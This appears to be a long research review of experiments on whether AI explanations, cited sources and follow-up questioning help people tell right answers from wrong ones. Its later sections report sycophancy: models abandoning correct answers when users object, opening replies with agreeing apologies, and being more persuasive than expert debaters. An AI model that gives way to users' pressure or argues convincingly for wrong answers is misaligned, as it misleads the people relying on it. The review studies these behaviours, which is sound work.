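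The two significant results are weaker than they look. Without these adjustments, the appendix comparison of the same groups gives the dual explanation an advantage of 7.3 points in correct judgements, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Such adjustments don't normally make a result more certain when each person sees only one kind of explanation. The adjusted analysis also includes 12 comparisons of people's judgements, and one in 20 would be significant by chance if the explanations made no difference.

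Explanations probably helped these participants a little, and the dual explanation probably led to fewer mistaken acceptances than the one-sided one. The study is too small to show whether a dual explanation is better than a trace.

Whether dual explanations or traces are better also depends on how reliable the model is. Suppose the acceptance rates stayed the same with a model that was right nine times in ten. Out of every 100 answers, users with dual explanations would accept 0.7 fewer wrong ones than users with traces, but reject 6.6 more right ones. Dual explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With a model that is right half the time, as in the experiment, the two would break even when both kinds of mistake did about equal harm. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a model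 they knew to be reliable.

### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, 72.4 per cent of the dual ones, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the traces. The explanations they most often found helpful were those that DeepSeek V3 had written without access to R1's reasoning.

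The paper's percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of judgements behind them, and these show a striking difference between traces and dual explanations:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 4 |
| trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 30 |
| dual explanation rated helpful | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 27 |
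| dual explanation rated unhelpful | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 | 2 |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they were much more selective when they found it unhelpful. Perhaps the traces that led to wrong answers were more often confused or circular, and readers noticed this even though they couldn't follow the chemistry. With dual explanations, the pattern reversed.

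The ratings came after the judgements, so some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. The numbers in some cells are also small. Still, the results suggest that satisfaction ratings are a poor way to choose between explanations, since the kind that people rated highest also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

Results also varied with how well participants thought they knew the problem. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, 58.9 per cent of judgements were correct with the trace, 57.0 per cent with the summary, 56.7 per cent with the dual explanation, 51.2 per cent with the one-sided explanation and 46.7 per cent with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation, at 80.0 per cent, and worst with the dual explanation, at 61.5 per cent. Each of these subgroups contains few judgements,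 but arguments against a right answer could plausibly unsettle someone who already knew it.

### Sources and inconsistencies

Most people ask chatbots factual questions more often than exam problems, and explanations of factual answers can include something to look up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. Participants looked for sources to check the details and took it as a bad sign when an explanation contradicted itself.

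The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, varying whether each response gave the right answer, included an explanation, and linked to sources. They counted any supporting detail as an explanation, whether or not it reflected how the model had produced the answer.

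Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Providing sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations would do so only if they increased reliance on right answers more than on wrong ones.

Ding and colleagues had found that even irrelevant citations raised trust, which seems to conflict with this result. But they measured trust in answers to people's own questions, without separating right answers from wrong ones. A source can make an answer look respectable and also let readers catch a mistake. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many people read the source.

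People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained contradictory statements than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Suppose a model claims that Tokyo has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Paris, then lists 1900, 1924 and 2024 for Paris and 1964 and 2021 for Tokyo. A reader who knows nothing about the Olympics can spot the contradiction by counting the dates.

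Kim and colleagues used inconsistencies that arose naturally in the models' responses rather than adding them at random. The inconsistent explanations may therefore have differed from the consistent ones in other ways, such as how plausible the wrong answer was. The result is still useful to lay readers, because they can look for contradictions without knowing the subject.

The study also found that people given an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is concerning when the model's answer is wrong, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

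### Flaws that readers notice and flaws they miss

Contradictions are only one way an explanation can go wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested three kinds of flaw in explanations of moral judgements. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers started with sound reasoning and introduced a single flaw. For example, if a picture showed a car in a parking bay for disabled drivers, with text saying the driver will be back in two minutes, an omission would leave out that the bay is reserved. A contradiction would describe the bay as reserved and later as open to everyone. A hallucination would mention a waiting wheelchair user who isn't in the picture.

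Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements:

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

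Some people also reported an error in sound reasoning, so subtracting that 15.5 per cent from the other figures shows how well readers told flawed reasoning from sound. The difference is about 54 percentage points for contradictions, 51 for hallucinations and 24 for omissions. Readers can find a contradiction in the text and compare an invented detail with the picture, but to notice an omission they have to think of something that isn't there. They may also fill in the missing step themselves and think it too obvious to mention, in which case the omission may do little harm.

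People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning. In 27.5 per cent of the cases with an omission, participants missed it and rated their agreement or trust highly, about twice the rate for the other two flaws.

This matters because omissions seem to be common. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in unaltered reasoning from six models, and omissions were the most frequent kind.

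One remedy is to ask a second model to look for gaps, and the researchers tested three prompts for this. When asked a general question about errors, the second models found 31 per cent of the omissions and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the sound explanations. When the prompt described the types of error, they found 79 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms. When it told them to look specifically for omissions, they found 90 per cent but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations. The difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate was therefore 59 percentage points with the second prompt and 40 with the third. A user who asks a model what is missing from an explanation will usually get an answer, even if nothing important is missing.

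The experiment can't show whether spotting flaws helps people reject wrong answers, because reasonable people disagree about which moral verdicts are wrong. The researchers compared the verdicts with labels from a benchmark, but their main analysis combines those that matched with those that didn't.

### Confident and hesitant wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50.4 per cent of explanations with hesitant wording such as "might" and "seems", 47.0 per cent with neutral wording, and 40.5 per cent with confident wording such as "clear" and "without doubt". Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement or trust.

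These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58 per cent. Part of the fall may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was reportedly strongest for omissions, so confident wording probably also hid some real flaws.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on whether people accepted answers to factual questions. They gave 68 people six questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with correct or flawed reasoning, which ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant sentence or neither. People accepted 96 per cent of answers when the ending was confident, 91 per cent when it was neither and 84 per cent when it was hesitant.

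This experiment couldn't show that hesitant wording protects people from mistakes, because the researchers made only the reasoning wrong. In their example, the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California, but it also includes the fact that the city is on the Atlantic and ends with the correct answer, "no". The researchers describe no wrong answers. If every answer was right, false trust would have been zero throughout, and the hesitant ending only made people reject more right answers.

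The same problem affects the result for flawed reasoning. People accepted 94 per cent of the answers with correct reasoning and 86 per cent of those with flawed reasoning. Noticing the flaw was sensible, but in this experiment it could only lead people to reject a right answer. Noticing flaws improves decisions only if flawed reasoning is more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Palod and colleagues cite research that found the correctness of a reasoning trace to be only loosely correlated with the correctness of its answer.

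Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the reasoning. Some saw it at once, some after a short delay, and others only if they pressed a button. The timing made no significant difference, though with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. In their comments, participants asked for separate steps they could check and links to the evidence for each.

Developers have tried to reduce over-reliance more directly. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested several interventions, which Palod and colleagues report reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model's claims against research papers, similarly reports that in such experiments, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer makes people rely less on wrong answers, but often slows them down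 and doesn't reliably improve their decisions overall. It adds that simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective, and cites two laboratory studies with better results. Showing uncertainty reduced over-reliance in one, and highlighting confidence helped people catch errors in the other.

An intervention can reduce over-reliance without improving judgement. In an invented example, a warning lowers users' acceptance of wrong answers from 50 to 40 per cent, and of right answers from 80 to 70 per cent. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points. If the model is right half the time, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) falls from 38 to 36 per cent. A company could report this as an improvement when users had only become more suspicious of all answers.

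In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's actual confidence helped users tell correct answers from incorrect ones because it gave them information about which answers were wrong. A warning that appears on every answer doesn't provide that information.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation improves people's decisions when it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Most explanations don't, which is why people given AI advice and an explanation rarely do better than both the AI alone and people alone.

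Suppose a model states that 8,051 is not prime. A reader checking this without help would have to divide by one prime after another, and would not find a factor until the 23rd prime, 83. If the model adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the reader can check the claim with one multiplication. Now suppose the model states that 8,053 is prime and explains that it has tried all the possible factors. This explanation is just as clear and happens to be true, but it saves the reader no work, because checking the claim still takes 24 divisions.

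Much of the evidence fits the thesis that explanations improve users' judgement when they give users something to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources let people check facts, while fluent supporting detail mainly gave them more to believe. Contradictions helped because readers could confirm them from the text alone. In the experiment on moral verdicts, readers caught the flaws they could point to and missed most of the omissions. A longer argument usually takes more work to check, which explains why longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments raised confidence without helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

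It may also be why explanations seemed to help a great deal in a recent study. In *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated how far one member of a network would trust another. If Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, for example, Ana may trust Carla to some extent. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97 per cent and their confidence by 24.73 per cent.

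If participants could see the network, they could have checked each step against it. But the explanations also justified the model's own answers, so participants could have improved just by copying those answers, particularly if most were right. The reported gain in accuracy doesn't show whether they checked or copied. The rise in confidence doesn't either, because persuasive explanations of wrong answers also raise confidence.

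The exam study is a harder case for the thesis. Citing Fok and Weld, Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't check, because people who can verify an answer don't need to rely on its explanation. They therefore tested explanations where the thesis predicts the least benefit. Their results can't show that explanations are useless when checking is possible. Even in their experiment, discrimination was higher with every kind of explanation than without one.

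One possible reply is that following a solution is easier than finding one. A participant who couldn't have worked out an integral might still notice a sign that changed between two lines. That would fit the thesis, but so would almost any result if one judges whether an explanation made checking easier by whether it helped. A proper test would measure how long people took to check each answer with and without its explanation, then see whether the time saved predicted how much better they became at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments described here did this.

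The thesis also doesn't easily explain the effect of confident wording. Readers reported fewer errors when "clearly" replaced "might", even though the change doesn't make a step any harder to check. It probably affected whether they tried to check at all.

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how long the check takes and how much a mistake would cost. If an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong and acting on the mistake would cost *L*, a check that would catch the mistake is worth up to *p* × *L*. The tenant would lose £360 by paying the £480 that the model calculated instead of the £120 she owes. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the answer is wrong, checking it is worth up to £36 of her time. An explanation that cuts the work from an afternoon to five minutes can make checking worthwhile.

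But an explanation has to make the right part of the reasoning easy to check. In the carpet example, that part is the rule for dividing up the cost, because the model's multiplication was correct even though its answer was wrong.

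## Questioning the model in conversation

The tenant can also ask the model which rule it applied to the carpet, what she would owe if the facts were different, or whether it is sure. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, argue in a 2026 article for Warwick Business School that such questioning is a more practical basis for everyday trust than looking inside the network. They call this approach interactive explainability.

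### How people trust each other's reasons

Their argument starts from the fact that human brains are opaque too. A brain has around 100 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections, which nobody, including its owner, can inspect. People still predict each other's behaviour and work together by asking for reasons, posing hypothetical cases and learning over time whom to believe.

One objection is that a model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with how it produced its answer, as Sarkar argues. Chater and Myers accept that this can happen, but point out that people's reasons are often made up as well. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means filling a gap with invented material without intending to mislead anyone. (Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for a model's wrong answers that vary by chance.)

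Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described classic evidence in 1977 that people can be unaware of what influences their choices. In one experiment, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason.

Chater and Myers conclude that people get along despite confabulation because they test each other's reasons. They propose testing language models in the same way, both before release and throughout their use.

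### Five probes on one problem

Chater and Myers list five kinds of probe. The table shows each one applied to the case of the tenant's £600 carpet, which was eight years into a ten-year life. The model based its figure on the eight years already used (£480) instead of the two remaining (£120). The replies are invented.

| Probe | What the tenant asks | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| changed assumption | What would I owe if the carpet had been brand new? | nothing |
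| request for justification | Why £480? | the carpet was eight years into a ten-year life, and eight-tenths of £600 is £480 |
| consistency check | What was the carpet worth just before I ruined it? | £120 |
| extended interaction | (later on) What would I owe for curtains that cost £200, last five years and were four years old? | £160 |
| cross-examination | If the carpet was worth £120, how can I owe £480? | a defence of £480, or a new figure |

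Changing the assumption exposes the mistake most clearly. The tenant doesn't need to know the rule to see that ruining a new carpet must cost more than ruining an old one.

The justification helps less because it states the rule, which she could look up. But if she has never thought about how carpets lose value, she may find it convincing.

The consistency check produces two conflicting figures. She can work out which is wrong if she realises that the landlord can't have lost more than the carpet was worth.

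The question about curtains gives false reassurance because the model consistently applies the same wrong rule. That rule gives £160, but the right answer is £40.

Cross-examining the model makes it address the conflict. But the questions also reveal that the tenant objects to £480, and the model may change its answer for that reason alone.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Chater and Myers raise some of the objections themselves. People share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, so they can reasonably expect others to have goals and beliefs roughly like their own. When a person gives a reason for a choice, it probably reflects, however imperfectly, the thinking behind it. That inference is much less secure for a language model.

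They also warn that a capable system could pass every probe and still be unreliable in ways that matter, or deceive the user, so they still want researchers to study the inside of models for safety and debugging. But they think practical trust depends more on whether a system behaves coherently, responds to challenges and corrects itself.

The analogy is also weak because people rarely rely on questioning alone. A court considers documents and other witnesses alongside cross-examination, and people can judge a friend's advice by how earlier advice turned out. But someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have only the conversation, in which the system that gave the answer also responds to questions about it.

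Whether questioning works is therefore something to measure. The simplest challenge, and probably one of the most common, is "are you sure?"

### What standing firm is worth

Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. When the user challenges it, the model keeps right answers 70 per cent of the time and wrong ones 50 per cent of the time. These rates are invented. Out of 100 such answers:

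| | Model keeps the answer | Model backs down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer was right | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| answer was wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

If the model keeps its answer, the chance that the answer was right rises to 56 out of 66, or about 85 per cent. If the model abandons it, the chance falls to 24 out of 34, or about 71 per cent. The user learns surprisingly little either way, since even an abandoned answer is still much more likely to be right than wrong.

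The same calculation is shorter with odds. An 80 per cent chance is odds of 4 to 1, and

odds after the reply = odds before × (rate for right answers / rate for wrong answers).

If a model keeps 70 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones when challenged, standing firm multiplies the odds that its answer is right by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and backing down multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A challenge is informative only if the model reacts very differently when it is right and when it is wrong. If it kept 95 per cent of both its right and wrong answers, its firmness would sound impressive but would not change the odds.

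### Measured rates

In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) measured both rates on multiple-choice questions, using three versions of Qwen3 and one of OLMo-2, all with open weights. After each answer, Lee replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model respond, and recorded its final choice.

The table uses Lee's rates in the calculation and keeps the starting chance at 80 per cent so that the rows are comparable. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Lee counted how many wrong answers became right, but other wrong answers may have changed to different wrong ones. The share of wrong answers kept is therefore a maximum, which makes the next column a minimum and the last one a maximum.

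| Model and questions | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept (at most) | Chance of being right if kept (at least) | Chance of having been right if dropped (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 80.3% | 66.3% | 83% | 70% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.2% | 63.2% | 85% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 86.4% | 56.8% | 86% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 87.4% | 56.9% | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96.4% | 50.4% | 88% | 23% |
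| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short replies | 91.6% | 87.7% | 81% | 73% |

When the models could reply in full, standing firm raised the chance that their answer was right to between 83 and 88 per cent, about the same as in the invented example. Backing down was often more informative than in the example. When Qwen3-4B dropped an answer to a school science question, that answer had probably been wrong.

The last row shows the effect of limiting replies to 96 tokens, a few sentences at most. Qwen3-4B then corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers on MMLU, compared with 43.2 per cent when it could write up to 1,024 tokens. With short replies, its reaction to the challenge was almost no help in judging whether it had been right.

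These models are small, with up to eight billion weights, and Lee switched off the reasoning mode in the Qwen models. Current commercial models may respond quite differently. The rates also come from a single challenge to answers on multiple-choice questions, whereas the tenant's answer is open-ended.

### Whether to accept the new answer

A user whose challenge makes the model change its answer has to decide whether to believe the new one. Lee gives a rule for this. If a model is right with probability *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers under challenge and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

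(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Challenging the model and taking its final answer therefore helps only if *a* is below the break-even point, *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B was right on 66.0 per cent of the MMLU questions, below its break-even point of 76.1 per cent, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. OLMo-2 was right on 76.6 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2 per cent. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points, though the drop could be due to chance.

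The rule implies that challenging answers is more likely to lower the accuracy of a better model, because it has more right answers that could change to wrong ones. If a model had Qwen3-4B's rates on MMLU but was right 95 per cent of the time, challenging every answer and accepting the result would lower its accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

Other researchers have found worse results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges without any content made models drop correct answers, and neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. If that is typical, a new answer needs checking before a user accepts it. Lee's short replies also produced few corrections, so the results may differ partly because some models could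 write more than others.

An apology at the start of a reply is a particularly poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 opened 80 per cent of its full replies to MMLU challenges by conceding to the user, but abandoned only about 20 per cent of its right answers. It often said something like "you're right, I apologise" and then kept the same answer.

### Agreement with the user

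Researchers usually study these changes of answer as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Training a model to hold its ground could also make it keep wrong answers. Lee tried something similar by altering Qwen3-4B's activations, with the model answering immediately and without reasoning. The strongest alteration cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1 per cent to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Users can't judge whether such a model's answer is right from its refusal to change it. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference when replies were short.

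How the user words the objection also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral dilemmas. Some answers change whenever a model answers again, so they compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection. In some conversations the user stated the opposite view with fair confidence. In others the user only expressed mild doubt. For four of the models, the objection increased changes of answer by these amounts, in percentage points:

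| | User states the opposite view | User expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the models, how easily one gave way to a stated opinion barely predicted how it would react to doubt. A user who has seen a chatbot stand up to one kind of objection therefore can't assume that it will stand up to another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared eleven wordings of a challenge, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that the more aggressive ones drew more agreement.

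Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so these figures can't show whether a change was for the better. Models gave way nearly 40 percentage points more often on dilemmas where their own first answers had varied, which suggests that giving way partly reflects real uncertainty. But Claude Sonnet 5 also changed 17.5 per cent more of its answers on dilemmas where it had given the same answer all 21 times, and there the user's opinion alone seems to have been enough to change them.

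Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. The user can at least check a new answer that comes with new working. Working that supports the old answer is less reassuring, because a derivation the researchers placed in the conversation could make a model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

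### Better questions than "are you sure?"

Asking "Are you sure?" signals the user's doubt but gives the model no new information. Three changes should make questioning more informative, though some of the evidence for them is indirect.

The user can remove the pressure to agree by asking the original question again in a new chat, without saying what she thinks. In Lee's tests, whether the model kept its answer when challenged separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of at least 0.57 for OLMo-2 and 0.65 for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, where 0.5 is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which measures agreement between repeated samples, reached 0.79. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but asking again has a clear advantage because there is no objection for the model to agree with.

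A user who stays in the same chat can ask the model to work through the problem again in full. A question that demands a one-word reply is a poor choice because it removes the room for correction that helped the Qwen models. Huang and Zhang also found that pressure shifts yes-or-no answers towards "no".

The most useful question is one she already knows the answer to. The question about a brand-new carpet is an example, because a model that has the rule backwards will give an absurd reply. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a model with the right rule passes such a test 90 per cent of the time and a model with the wrong rule passes 30 per cent of the time. An answer that was 80 per cent likely to be right becomes 92 per cent likely if the model passes, and 36 per cent likely if it fails. A badly chosen question would be worse at distinguishing the two rules, and one about a carpet halfway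 through its life would be useless, because both rules give £300.

This works for answers that follow from a rule, but not for an isolated fact, such as the year a library opened, because there is no assumption to change. The user then needs a source, so "where can I check that?" is a better question than "why?" or "are you sure?"

### Experiments with conversational explanations

Researchers have also tested whether people understand an AI system better when they can ask questions about it. In the four experiments below, the system being explained was a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories or scores them), not a language model. Two of the experiments used a language model, but only to hold the conversation.

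In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 people the decisions of three image classifiers on five pictures, with highlights marking the parts of each picture that had mattered. The classifiers made identical decisions, so participants had to use the highlights to work out which one would be most accurate on new pictures. Half of them then discussed the highlights by text with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading the same material. Everyone then repeated the test.

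| Highlighting method and group | Chose the best classifier, before → after | Trust in the method (1 to 7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation clearly helped people use the highlights. But trust rose by almost the same amount with both methods, even though people who had discussed LIME still chose the wrong classifier nearly half the time. The researchers had selected pictures on which the better classifiers had more sensible highlights, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation would help people notice misleading highlights.

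An expert can adapt to each person, so it is hard to tell whether the expertise or the chance to ask made the difference. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by giving everyone the same information about a classifier that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a full report on the classifier's predictions. The other chose from a list of set questions and got the same information one answer at a time. Participants then predicted the classifier's output without help.

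The group that asked questions predicted the model's behaviour better (*p* = 0.004), but they didn't feel that they understood it better and were no more confident. Persuasive explanations tend to do the reverse, raising people's confidence without improving their predictions. The result calls for some caution because the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited, after excluding those who had dropped out, rushed or failed attention checks.

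The participants who improved most also asked more often what would happen if one detail changed and everything else stayed the same, which is the first of Chater and Myers' probes. Yet both this group and the group that improved least rated the answers to that question as the least useful. Each group had only 15 people, and the better learners may simply have been more curious.

### When conversation increases over-reliance

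The clearest test of whether understanding a system helps people decide when to follow it had poor results. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an online experiment at TU Delft in which 306 people judged ten loan applications with advice from a classifier that was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their minds.

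Some participants saw only the classifier's advice. Others could explore explanations of it on a dashboard, through a chatbot with a fixed menu, or through a similar chatbot that compared the classifier's reasons with their own. A final group could type any question to a GPT-4-based assistant.

| | Kept their own right decision against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong decision to right advice | Final accuracy | Minutes spent |
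|---|---|---|---|---|
| advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| menu chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| menu chatbot using their own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

When given wrong advice, people who talked to the GPT-4 assistant kept a correct decision only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for people who had no explanation. They spent almost three times as long on the task but were about as accurate, and they would have done better by following the classifier every time.

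The percentages for each group are rough because each person received only three pieces of wrong advice (ten applications at 70 per cent accuracy). The difference between the GPT-4 group and the dashboard group was still statistically significant, so the assistant seems to have added to the over-reliance that explanations had already caused.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation gave people a better understanding of the classifier than the dashboard did, but the paper's own test of that hypothesis did not support it. The GPT-4 group were also significantly worse than the dashboard group at identifying which details had most influenced the classifier. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something much better than they do. A fluent assistant could easily strengthen that illusion.

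### Telling people what an explanation can't show

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied how such an illusion might arise by interviewing nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants interpreted the explanations correctly when these contained the information they wanted. When that information was missing, participants rarely said so and instead relied on an assumption they had made up.

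For example, one explanation showed how much each detail had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Four people misread this as showing how the score would change if a detail increased. They couldn't tell from the fact that someone's three loans lowered the score whether a fourth would lower it further. The researchers call this confabulation too, likening the reasons users invented about the system to those people invent for their own choices.

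Neither more explanations nor an ordinary chatbot that answered questions reliably corrected the participants. Some participants treated the new information as confirmation of what they already believed. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and provides a different explanation that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanation from the network.

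They tested this chatbot, which they call Explanation Navigator, on 316 people. After practising, participants answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of the ten, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People gave that response this often:

| | Explanation only | Chatbot explains the limits | Chatbot also gives another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
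| contribution of each detail | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| curve showing the effect of changing one detail | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People also got better at the questions that the explanation could answer, so a chatbot that keeps pointing out limits doesn't seem to just teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. With the contribution scores, their accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. They did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand, so a company that relied on that rating would have missed most of the benefit.

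Xuan and colleagues measured whether people understood the explanations, while He and colleagues measured whether people followed the advice. Explanation Navigator might not reduce over-reliance at all, since nobody in its experiment had to accept or reject a decision.

These results are also hard to apply to a chatbot's own answers. In all four experiments, the information about the classifier came from an expert or from software that ran tests on it. When the tenant asks a chatbot why she owes £480, no separate software examines how the model reached that figure. A closer equivalent for language models would be an assistant that reruns the prompt with one detail changed and reports the result.

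### Persuasion in conversation

Chater and Myers say that people earn trust partly by responding well to challenges. This is a reasonable test of a person, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to defend a claim about it. The test loses its value if a model can defend a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one.

There is good evidence that models are very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared an AI system with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue best and had an average of eight hours' paid preparation. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI system shifted attitudes by 4.6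 points more than the debaters did (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

This contest tested persuasion on policy questions, where people can reasonably disagree. It doesn't show how often a chatbot talks someone into a factual mistake, and a chatbot answering a question about a carpet isn't asked to persuade anyone. Still, it shows that losing an argument to a model is weak evidence that the model is right, since people can lose to it even on topics that expert debaters have chosen for themselves.

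Suppose that when a user asks "are you sure?", a model defends its right answers convincingly 90 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 85 per cent of the time. If an answer was 80 per cent likely to be right beforehand, a convincing defence raises that only to 81 per cent. The user will probably feel much more confident than that, particularly if she raised several objections and the model answered them all.

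She is better protected when she asks about a case she can judge for herself. The model might produce a very good defence of £480, but she would be unlikely to believe that she could ruin a brand-new carpet and owe nothing.

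## Arguments for and against an answer as an aid to judgement

The tenant can find the mistake behind the £480 by asking about a brand-new carpet, but only if they think to ask. A system could instead give arguments against its answer as well as for it. The tenant would then have to compare the arguments, which may be easier than thinking of an objection.

### Judging arguments and producing them

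The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people judge other people's arguments better than they produce their own. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved the ability to reason to convince others and to recognize bad arguments. People looking for reasons to support their own opinion tend to stop at the first one that seems good enough, but they are much more demanding about reasons for an opinion they don't share.

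In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested whether people judge an argument more critically when they think it is someone else's. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, and the researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if somebody else had written it. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument. They did so more often when their original answer was wrong, so they weren't just being more critical of every argument.

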